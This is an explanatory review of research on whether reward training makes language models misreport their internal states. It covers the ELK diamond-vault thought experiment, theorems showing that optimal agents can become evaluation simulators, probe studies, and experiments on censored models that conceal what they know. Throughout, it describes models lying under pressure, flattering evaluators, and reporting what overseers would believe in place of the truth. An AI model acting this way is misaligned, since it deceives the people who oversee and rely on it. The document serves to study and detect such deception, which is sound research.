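# When training a model to be correct makes it misreport its own internal states

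## What it means for a model to report its own state

A large language model is a program trained first to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and then to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Most of its output is about the world, but some describes the model itself, such as how sure it is, how it reached an answer or whether it took a shortcut. Developers and safety evaluators rely on these descriptions because little other evidence about a model's inner workings is as easy to get. Yet most training rewards a model for being correct about the world, and very little of it checks whether the model describes itself correctly. Depending on the case, rewarding correctness might make these self-descriptions less accurate, leave them unchanged or improve them.

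Suppose a model is asked when a bridge was built and how sure it is, and it replies that the year was 1932 and that it is 90 per cent sure. An archive can confirm or refute the year but not the 90 per cent, which is a claim about how strongly the model's computation favoured 1932 over other years. A calibration test could count how many of a thousand answers the model gave with 90 per cent confidence were correct, but it would not show whether the figure fitted this particular answer.

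An internal state is a property of a model's computation that a report can describe, such as what the model represents as true, how sure it is, or what drove its answer. A self-report is any output in which the model describes its internal state or behaviour, including its stated confidence and the reasoning it writes before answering. Neither term implies that the model is conscious.

### Truthful, honest and faithful

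A truthful statement matches the world. An honest statement matches the speaker's belief, so an honest model says what it takes to be most probable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical form of this definition. A faithful statement matches the internal state or process it claims to describe.

Friedl and colleagues use the example of a football referee to distinguish honesty from truth. His linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time, so when they mistakenly signal offside, he trusts them and gives offside. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes, so when they correctly report that a goal was onside, he discounts the report and disallows the goal. Both calls are honest but false. The first referee lacked the correct information, while the second had it but didn't use it because of his false belief about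 the linesmen.

A statement can also be true and dishonest. Suppose the archive gives 1931 for the bridge, but when researchers ask the model a hundred times, it answers 1932 sixty times, 1931 twenty times, and various other years the rest of the time. If the model answers 1931 because a user hints that he expects it, the answer is true, but it is not the model's best guess.

| Reply | Truthful about the year | Honest about the year | Faithful about confidence |
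|---|---|---|---|
| "1932, about 60 per cent sure" | no | yes | yes |
| "1932, I am certain" | no | yes | no |
| "1931, about 20 per cent sure" | yes | no | yes |
| "1931, I am certain" | yes | no | no |

If the correct year is 1931, a grader who checks only the year gives full marks to "1931, I am certain" and none to "1932, about 60 per cent sure", even though the second answer accurately describes the model's own state.

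Evaluators have often confused accuracy with honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain that developers present tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, which makes a model that merely knows more appear more honest. Their benchmark distinguishes what a model states, what it believes and what is true. A lie is a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it, while an inaccuracy is a false belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date, but the result shows that a model can become more knowledgeable without becoming more honest.

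In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call a model's statement "I am confident" faithful if the model would probably give the same answer when asked again, whether or not the answer is right. By this definition, a wrong answer that the model would repeat every time is an honest mistake, and the way to fix it is to give the model more knowledge.

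### What the training signal depends on

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to raise a score. Developers use three main kinds of score, and none of them compares a self-report with the state it describes.

A language model is first trained to imitate text. For each token in a passage (a word or a piece of one), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), where xₜ is the token at position t and θ is the model's weights. The score is high when the model gave a high probability to what the human author wrote next. The model's state affects the score in a loose sense, because its computation produces the probabilities, but nothing in the formula rewards a correct description of that state. If a forum post reads "I'm fairly sure it was 1932",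 the model scores well by predicting how sure the poster was. First-person talk learned this way is not tied to the state of the model that produces it. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious and one that denies it.

After this stage, a model does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of unrelated web pages. Developers therefore apply the same objective again to example dialogues, which teach the question-and-answer format. This can make the model's self-reports wrong, because the examples are fixed while the right expression of doubt depends on what the particular model knows. Yona and colleagues observe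 that an example that teaches "I don't know" for a fact the model knows trains it to report ignorance it does not have.

Preference training replaces the fixed text with human judgement. People compare two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x, and developers fit a separate reward model r to the comparisons, so that the probability of a rater preferring y₁ is exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with a high r, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The reward depends only on the prompt and the words of the answer. A rater who reads "I am 90 per cent sure" can find the phrase reassuring or irritating but cannot see whether it matches the model's internal state. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style, and style includes how confident an answer sounds.

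Outcome-based reinforcement learning, which developers usually call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, does not use a rater. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), one motive was to stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward model. A program checks the model's answer y, and in the simplest version the reward is 1 if y equals the reference answer y* and 0 otherwise. As *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) sets out, the model commonly writes some reasoning z before y. The program checks only y, so the reward is the same whether or not the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer. This kind of training takes a growing share of the effort put into leading models. Lambert puts post-training at about 5 per cent of the computing power behind DeepSeek's R1, the model that popularised the method, and reports that the scale has risen steeply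 since.

Scoring a model's answers without checking its internal state does not necessarily corrupt its self-reports. In Friedl and colleagues' referee example, an infallible video check rewards the referee for every correct call, so his best policy is to say what he believes, even though he is sometimes wrong. Rewarding truth can therefore reward honesty indirectly. This argument applies when the model is asked for the year of the bridge, but not when it is asked how sure it is, because the reward for the right year is the same whatever confidence the model reports.

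### How researchers estimate an internal state

Judging whether a model's report is honest or faithful requires an independent estimate of the internal state it describes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint research agenda, acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition when nobody can tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true.

Reading a self-report more closely does little to show whether it is true. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four frontier models from late 2025 an impossible data-entry task and had them rate their discomfort from 1 to 7 with every action. One tool was described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to a neutral condition, but it did nothing to the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, and a tool with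 a neutral description had a smaller effect. The reports may have been false, or the description may have changed how the models processed the task, much as a sugar pill can ease pain, and the reports tracked that change. As Szeider says, behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The simplest of the three methods is repeated sampling. Researchers ask the same question many times and count how often the answers conflict. The spread is the model's intrinsic uncertainty. Ren and colleagues use a similar method to estimate belief. They ask about a proposition three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the replies disagree. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on any commercial system. But it measures only outputs. A model that repeats a trained falsehood in every neutral setting will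 appear to believe it, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. Its main weakness is that it may have learned something that only correlates with the property in the training examples. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which probes for truth failed on new kinds of material. Even with a good probe, researchers must decide when to take the reading. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four states, including wellbeing and interest, in eight models, and compared the readings with the models' own ratings from 0 to 9. Asking for a rating moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. Where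 ratings and probe readings were related at all, the reading taken after the question explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while the reading taken before it explained only 2.0 per cent. This suggests that the state the researchers wanted to measure had largely gone by the time the model gave its rating.

Neither sampling nor probing shows that the state produces the report. To test this, researchers change the activations, usually by adding a vector that represents a concept, and check whether the report changes too. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require such a causal link for genuine introspection. But an added vector also disturbs much else. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model along the direction for one state, its rating of that state usually moved as expected, in 25 of 32 combinations of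 model and state. Yet the rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32, so the ratings were influenced by internal states without reliably identifying which ones.

### Four ways a self-report can fail

Sometimes a model has no access to the state it reports, meaning that nothing that shapes the report depends on that state. The report may still be correct. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, mentions a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture. Song and colleagues, cited in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), found no privileged self-knowledge when they questioned models about their grasp of language. Training a model to report a state it does not represent requires first making it represent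 that state.

In a different case, a model has access to the state but never learned to use it in a report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) provides the best candidate. It describes adding a "pain" direction to the activations of three open models while they worked on neutral tasks. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, named the pain in none of 2,880 trials. The state was still present, since probes distinguished it from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy and it changed behaviour. When the 32B model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent under the sadness direction. After brief training on 80 tasks, the smaller models reported the state without error on 40 new ones. However, they may not have had access to the state before, since the training might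 have built a missing connection, and a version trained on some states carried over poorly to others.

Ferrara's controls show what is needed to rule out simpler explanations in such experiments. Sham runs identify models that report a change whether or not one was made. Random vectors, scaled to disrupt the output as much as the real vector, identify models that detect only disruption. In another condition, the model sees its own altered text without the added vector. In a further one, it judges a passage it didn't write while the vector is active, which tests whether the vector biases all its judgements about emotion.

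Training can also teach a model to repeat words that earned reward, or that filled its example dialogues, instead of reporting a state that is available to it. Yona and colleagues raise the risk that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question names an obscure person. Such hedges would often look apt but would not depend on the model's own uncertainty. Stock denials of feeling may be another example, and *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) examines them in 115 models. A denial alone is weak evidence of this, though, because a model with nothing to report would also produce one. Ferrara tested the possibility directly in one model, using an add-on that removes the trained denial. The model's answers changed, but it gave the same unemotional reply in every condition and still did not name the pain, so the denial was not what prevented the report in that case.

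Finally, a model can conceal a belief, stating it when nothing is at stake and contradicting it when the situation favours a falsehood. Concealment differs from a learned phrase because the report varies with the incentive. Ren and colleagues used pressure prompts to test for this reversal, and the ten models in their main comparison lied in between 27 and 63 per cent of cases. They did not trace the lies to a particular stage of training, although they suspect that design choices and fine-tuning matter more than raw capability.

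Only learned substitution and concealment count as corruption by training. A model that lacks access to its state, or never learned to report it, had no accurate self-report for training to corrupt. To show corruption, a researcher needs the model's report and an estimate of its state, before and after the training being studied, because training can change the state as well as the report. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models are well calibrated about their own uncertainty after pre-training and that later stages degrade this calibration. If so, an overconfident answer may accurately report the state of a model that training has made overconfident.

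## Why correct feedback does not guarantee honest answers

Honesty is the referee's best policy because the infallible video check covers every call he makes. Developers have no such check for every question a model will face. They can reward correct answers only when they can find out the truth, but they most need a model's help when they can't. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting honest answers about facts that the person asking cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a thought experiment about a diamond.

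### The diamond and the camera

An AI controls the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and mechanical devices. The AI's core is a predictor, a learned model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. A sequence that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a picture in front of the lens, can therefore earn the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe.

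More cameras would make such plans harder to find, but the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system. Christiano and his co-authors prefer to get the missing information from the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the feed will still show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, its computation must reflect the tampering somewhere. They add a second output, called a reporter, that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?"

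To train the reporter, people need questions whose answers they know. They could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that they understand everything that happens, including any clumsy tampering. They would reward the reporter for correct answers and hope it stays honest when a stronger AI takes over. According to the 2021 report, this hope is plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is going on and the most natural way to answer may be to put that into words.

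A direct translator is a reporter that answers questions by translating the predictor's representation into human categories. Suppose people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, while the predictor represents what occupies each point in space. The direct translator finds the points that the diamond occupies, checks which human category they fall under, and reports that category.

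An evaluation simulator, which the 2021 report calls a human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions, and gives that conclusion as its answer. It does not use the predictor's internal representation of the room. In training, people always conclude correctly, so the simulator and the direct translator give the same answers and both get a perfect score. They disagree only when a stronger AI tampers in a way that no person would notice. In that case, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

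The simulator's answer is a case of learned substitution, in which the model gives the evaluator's opinion in place of its own. It is not an honest mistake, because the predictor got the video right by representing the tampering. Training failed to produce an honest reporter, rather than spoiling an existing one, and the score did not show this failure.

### Putting the problem into mathematics

Friedl and colleagues restate the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Chance variables describe the environment, a decision variable represents the agent's action, and a utility variable gives the reward. For every variable except the decision, the diagram specifies the probability of each value given the variables that point to it. The agent's policy specifies the probability of each decision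 given what the agent observes.

For example, an AI might answer questions about the weather. The weather, Y, is a chance variable that can be sun, rain or fog, and it influences a set of instrument readings. The AI sees these readings and a question, and its answer is the decision D. The utility U is 1 if D equals Y and 0 otherwise. A developer who can look out of the window can compute U, because Y is observable to her. If the question is about a remote island, Y is latent, meaning she can't observe it, so she can't base a reward on it directly. Formally, a training strategy consists of a utility function that uses only variables the developers can observe, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and a dataset into a trained agent.

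An answer's truthfulness depends on a diagram of how the world works, and its honesty depends on a diagram of how the agent believes the world works. Let P(y) be the probability that the agent's own model assigns to the value y given its observations. The answer y is honest if P(y) ≥ P(ŷ) for every possible value ŷ. For example, an AI that assigns a probability of 60 per cent to sun, 20 per cent to rain and 20 per cent to fog is honest if it answers "sun". This definition covers single assertions, but stated probabilities, which developers can reward with scoring rules, need a different one.

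The diagrams can also represent changed circumstances, such as fog becoming common or an instrument breaking, by altering some of the probabilities. Each resulting set of probabilities is a distribution. Training covers only some distributions, and the question is what the agent does under the others.

### When the honest answer is also the true one

Theorem 4.1, the paper's encouraging result, shows that if an agent's observations are enough to identify the true answer, its best guess is always correct once its capability exceeds a certain level. Above that level, the honest policies and the truthful policies are the same.

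The proof builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), in which Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that any agent that performs nearly as well as possible under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A capable agent here is one with low regret δ, the gap between the best achievable expected reward and the expected reward under the agent's policy. As δ shrinks, the agent's probabilities approach the true ones, with an error of at most Cδ for some constant C. If the observations identify the truth, the correct model gives it a probability of 1, so the agent gives it at least 1 − Cδ and gives any alternative at most Cδ. Once Cδ is below one half, the truth is the agent's most probable value. With C = 4 and δ = 0.05, for example, the truth gets at least 0.8 and no alternative gets more than 0.2.

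The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet three conditions. First, the agent's observations must determine the answer, which excludes the referee whose linesmen are wrong once in a hundred calls. Second, the best policy must depend on the circumstances, since otherwise an agent could do well without learning anything about them. Third, the agent's decision must not change any of the other things its reward depends on. A system that answers quiz questions meets this last condition, but an AI that moves the vault's doors does not, and a chatbot whose users act on its advice may not either. Friedl and colleagues cite work by Ceriscioli and Mohan that partly extends the theorem to such cases.

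Theorem 4.1 links a capable agent's beliefs to the truth, but does not show whether the agent will report those beliefs when nobody can check.

### Errors that a model can learn

For the less encouraging results, Friedl and colleagues add a variable E to the diagram, representing the answer the evaluator judges to be right. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. They generously assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only because it lacks information.

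An evaluator makes a learnable mistake when, given what the agent observes, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Graders make such a mistake if they always take a glass replica for the diamond, but not if they just press the wrong button now and then, because the truth is then still the best prediction of their verdict.

According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. When a replica stands on the pedestal, the evaluator's most probable verdict is "diamond", so an agent that maximises its reward answers "diamond". But by Theorem 4.1, such an agent believes the object is a replica, so it gives an answer it does not believe.

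Suppose that training consists of 1,000 questions, each worth one point if the answer matches the grader's verdict.

| Errors in the grading | Truthful policy | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 learnable errors | 980 | 1,000 |
| 20 random slips | 980 | 980 |

If the 20 errors all involve replicas, the truthful policy loses 20 points for being right, and the simulator loses none. Grading that is 98 per cent accurate can therefore make a dishonest policy score highest. More questions of the same kind do not help, since with 10,000 the truthful policy would lose 200 points. If the errors are random, both policies lose the same number of points, because nobody can predict the errors and the simulator's best guess at the verdict is the truth. A large model might memorise the random errors and recover the points, but this would not help it on new questions.

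The theorem applies only to agents with the highest possible score, 1,000, so it does not cover a model that settles at 980. It also determines what the agent does only on the training distributions. A policy that agrees with the graders about replicas and is honest about everything else also scores 1,000, and the proof does not rule it out. The step about belief relies on Theorem 4.1, which requires capability across a wide range of changed circumstances, while Theorem 5.1 requires it only in training. The step therefore seems to need training varied enough to cover that range.

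Christiano and colleagues think errors in the data are easier to deal with than the problem that remains even when the data has no errors. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, so that arbitrary human preferences do not count against honesty. A second AI could point out how a grader might be wrong, and graders could then decline to judge the doubtful cases. Developers could also look for the few questions that push the model most strongly towards simulation, and relabel or discard them. Christiano and colleagues think that with enough care, even an error rate of one in a billion might be achievable. They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the same problem earlier, was more worried about errors when systems are very powerful.

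### When the feedback contains no errors

In the first row of the table, the feedback is perfect and the scores are equal. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. Let U reward the true answer and V reward agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right, no training result can distinguish a model that pursues U from one that pursues V.

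Their example is an AI that labels computer programs as correct or faulty. A human engineer checks the training programs and is right about all of them. The AI may learn to predict whether a program is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and both policies are optimal in training. The two policies give different answers on programs whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

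Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on at least one other distribution. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

To prove it, Friedl and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for V under every distribution. Because U and V coincide in training, this agent also gets full marks for truth there. The strategy may output any agent with full marks, including this one, which repeats the evaluator's mistakes when circumstances change. The proof does not need the conditions of Theorem 4.1, so Theorem 5.2 applies more widely. In the diamond example, both policies finish training with 1,000 points. On 100 new questions involving tampering that no person can see,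 the direct translator can answer all of them correctly, while the simulator gets every one wrong.

Better evaluators reduce the number of such questions but do not remove the ambiguity. One proposal in the 2021 report is to have the person who planned the tampering label the data. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The planner knows he used number 9, while an observer may check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer now loses points, but one that checks all 100 weaknesses for the observer does not. It would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but a reporter that imitates people would then predict what these better-informed people would conclude. Developers could avoid Theorem 5.2 by improving the evaluator alone only if they made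 it infallible in every situation the model might encounter.

### How much depends on indifference

Theorem 5.2 shows that training may output a simulator, but it gives no probability. The theorem would hold whether this happened in half of all training runs or in one in a million. Its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference, which is that training may output any agent that gets full marks. If a simulator gets full marks, then training may output a simulator. The proof adds a precise account of when a simulator gets full marks.

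Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output either. Learning more about the algorithm could therefore make the assumption of indifference false. In their abstract, they omit the indifference condition and describe the result as covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. This claim is stronger than what they prove, because a training method that takes only behaviour as its input can still reliably favour one of two agents that behave alike in training.

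Real training methods have such preferences. Many models can fit the same data perfectly but disagree about new cases, and a training method favours some of these models over others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls this preference an implicit inductive bias, because nobody designed the learning algorithm to have it. Researchers often interpret it as a bias towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work is discussed in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), chose the weights of a small network at random and found that it tended to compute functions with short descriptions.

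Whether a bias towards simplicity helps depends on the task. Every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, as *Solomonoff induction* points out, and these suit some data and not others. The network's design also affects these assumptions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that new activation functions, the small non-linear operations inside a network, changed the bias and improved generalisation on certain datasets, although the standard choice already suited the classic image datasets very well. In the diamond example, a bias towards simplicity protects honesty only if the direct translator is the simpler reporter.

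Suppose training minimises the number of mismatches with the grader plus λ times the complexity of the policy, where λ sets the strength of the bias towards simplicity. Let T be the complexity of the direct translator and S that of the simulator. With perfect data, training selects the direct translator if T is less than S, and the simulator if S is less than T. With the 20 learnable errors, training selects the direct translator only if λ(S − T) is greater than 20. A bias in favour of honesty therefore allows training to tolerate some errors, as Christiano and colleagues also argue.

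Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones. The strong models copied some of the weaker models' mistakes but corrected others without ever seeing the right answers. They presumably made these corrections because the true pattern was simpler for them than the pattern with the mistakes in it. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), who cite these experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, expect a model to learn an error whenever a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, explains a lot of the feedback.

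In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned one point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the question. If those values were evenly spread, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer earned the same on average, so the reward barely favoured either honesty or flattery. Ordinary training hardly changed the model's false-positive rate, which went from 47.4 to 47.9 per cent. When the reward did not decide between the two policies, the model kept its existing habit of accepting many wrong answers.

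The researchers then told the model in each training prompt how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time they described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a description the model had not seen in training. The false-positive rate fell to 21.6 per cent on average, while a control group with shuffled descriptions stayed at 47.6 per cent. Six of the nine training runs improved strongly, but the other three remained sycophantic. The result shows that information about the evaluator can change how a model generalises from bad feedback. But the experiment used one-digit sums, which anyone can check, so it did not test cases where people cannot tell what is true. In such cases, a simulator given a description of an ideal evaluator might answer with what people imagine that evaluator would accept.

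### Which policy is simpler?

Much of the 2021 report is about whether some penalty could make training favor the direct translator. The authors propose a penalty, look for a conceivable predictor for which it fails, and try again.

A simulator can be simpler than a direct translator when the predictor is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world and draw conclusions, but the size of that model is fixed. A direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears inside the predictor, but that specification grows with the predictor. The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live and die by three simple rules. In the example, people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that move and collide, while the predictor tracks every cell. A direct translator must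 store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The rules people use to predict the objects' behaviour grow more slowly, so beyond some size the simulator is the shorter program. It may be shorter still if the predictor already contains a model of people that the reporter can reuse.

Developers could instead penalise computation time. A simulator has to reason from the video to a human conclusion for every question, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The translator loses this advantage if the answer is spread over trillions of variables and the human reasoning is easy. Harder training questions might restore it, but only if they are hard for the simulator alone. An encrypted message would be hard for both reporters. The authors consider this approach more promising than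 those they had tried before, because a clever choice of questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

Another idea is to penalise the reporter for relying on results the predictor computes late. A simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last, whereas a direct translator can read the diamond's location from an earlier stage, so the penalty should favour the direct translator. The counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be, so a reporter penalised for relying on late results will answer "safe".

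Patterns across many answers might also reveal a dishonest reporter. Suppose an innocent-looking action helps an attacker in a way that people do not understand. After this action, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49 per cent and a successful defence 1 per cent, so it expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. People would give each a probability of 1 per cent. When the diamond looks safe, a reporter that simulates these people treats the two explanations as equally likely, so over many cases it reports tampering 25 per cent of the time and a defence 25 per cent of the time. It reports both together in only 0.5 per cent of cases, although two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6 per cent. The direct translator reports 49 per cent and 1 per cent, with an overlap of about 0.5 per cent, as expected for unrelated events. Developers could penalise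 the suspicious pattern, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that a reporter might learn to adjust its answers to remove it, and that in some cases this would take less computation than translating directly.

The Alignment Research Center, the institute behind the 2021 report, held a contest for outside researchers to find better methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to those that overcame the counterexamples known so far, but it found new counterexamples to the main families of winning ideas. One proposal required answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera faster at each attempt, until at the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct translator answers almost the same way about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". However, a predictor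 might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" would then be a small change inside the predictor but a large one in the world, so even an honest reporter would have to make sudden jumps.

These counterexamples show that each penalty can fail for some conceivable predictor. They provide little evidence about how often it would fail for existing models, because they were designed to help find a method that works in the worst case. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that has never been rewarded for raising alarms is unlikely to report a theft that people would not suspect, unless it is drawing on what the predictor represents. The safeguard fails if developers reward the reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with each other.

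### Shared concepts and access to the inside

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. This removes the problem of mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human one, which the institute's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, calls the core difficulty. Theorem 5.2 shows that the risk exists even under this favorable assumption, when there is nothing to translate. For Theorem 4.1, however, the assumption limits where the result applies. If nothing in the agent's model corresponds to "the diamond", the agent has no most probable value to report, and the definition of honesty does not apply.

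The assumption of shared variables also removes the main reason to expect the simulator to be simpler than a direct translator, because the translator no longer needs a long dictionary. But in the formal model, the evaluator's verdict is also one of the agent's variables, so reporting the most probable verdict is about as simple as reporting the most probable truth. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to expect one over the other.

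*two challenges for elk* raises a further difficulty: how to tell a model's beliefs from its other representations. A system has to represent outcomes it does not expect in order to plan ahead, and opinions it does not share in order to predict people. A reporter could accurately report one of these representations without revealing what the model believes.

The theorems also cover only training whose reward depends on what the developers can observe, which here is the agent's behaviour, not its beliefs. A direct translator and a simulator can give identical answers but compute them from different parts of the predictor. Examining activations, or changing them and observing the effect on the answers, might therefore distinguish them even when no score on checkable questions can. Friedl and colleagues list feedback based on such methods as future work.

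Even with access to a model's internals, researchers still have to work out what the parts they find represent. The 2021 report warns that they might look for the part of a network that represents "there is a diamond" and instead find the part that represents "people think there is a diamond". If they train a probe only on cases where people are right, both parts will fit the labels equally well. To find out which one the probe reads, they need cases where they know the truth and the model has information suggesting that people will get it wrong.

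## Testing whether models say what they know

To test whether a probe detects the truth or only the answer a model is about to give, researchers need models whose knowledge and answers differ in a known way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 of them by fine-tuning a separate copy of each of eight language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The training data gave the correct answer if the prompt contained the name Alice, and the answer produced by a faulty rule if it contained the name Bob. The rule was systematic, so a model could learn it. For example, Bob says a city is in the northern hemisphere whenever it lies east of Greenwich, and he accepts the result of an addition only if its first digit is one too high.

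The researchers trained probes on activations from Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. The model's output matches the correct answer for Alice, so only Bob's questions show which of the two a probe detects.

Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the hard questions, probes that followed Bob's answers averaged 0.53, and probes trained on the truth in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87. The best method for transferring a probe from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones reached 0.79, which recovered about three quarters of the gap between those averages, (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53). When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89 per cent of the gap.

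Probes in the middle layers usually matched the true answer, but probes in the late layers sometimes matched whatever the model was about to output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's own questions, which requires no labels from Bob. They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across layers for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95.

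The design favoured the probes, because the fine-tuning that taught the model false answers also kept rewarding true ones. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of training a small add-on, the best method's recovery on hard questions fell from 76 to 69 per cent. Later work has looked for the same gap in models not built for an experiment, and has replaced the probe's single score with answers in words.

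### Knowledge behind censored answers

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort certain political subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used this censorship to study concealment in ordinary released models. They wrote 960 questions on twelve subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and kept 90 of those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. For comparison, they collected more than 1,500 facts from repeated answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and checked them with a third model. An automated judge gave each answer an "honesty score" from 0 to 100. The score measures whether an answer is true and complete, so a low score indicates dishonesty only if the model knows the facts.

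The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. Over ten attempts at each question, Qwen3-32B stated the fact correctly more often than it contradicted it for 69 per cent of the facts. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, did so for only 26 per cent, but this rose to 73 per cent after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. The examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must already have known them.

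The table gives the average honesty scores for single answers. GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 43 | 17 | 15 | 27 |
| Truthful examples in the prompt | 66 | 26 | 77 | 51 |
| Continuing a plain document | 63 | 35 | 83 | 76 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52 | 40 | not tested | not tested |

For the second row, the researchers put 16 factual questions, each with a correct answer the model had given, before the sensitive one. For the third, they removed the formatting that marks a conversation and had the model continue a document containing the question, a censored reply and the opening words of an "unbiased" reply. Telling the models to be completely honest helped less, raising Qwen3-32B's score from 43 to 52 and the smaller model's from 17 to 20. Letting the two Qwen3 models reason before answering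 made no significant difference, and no method eliminated false answers.

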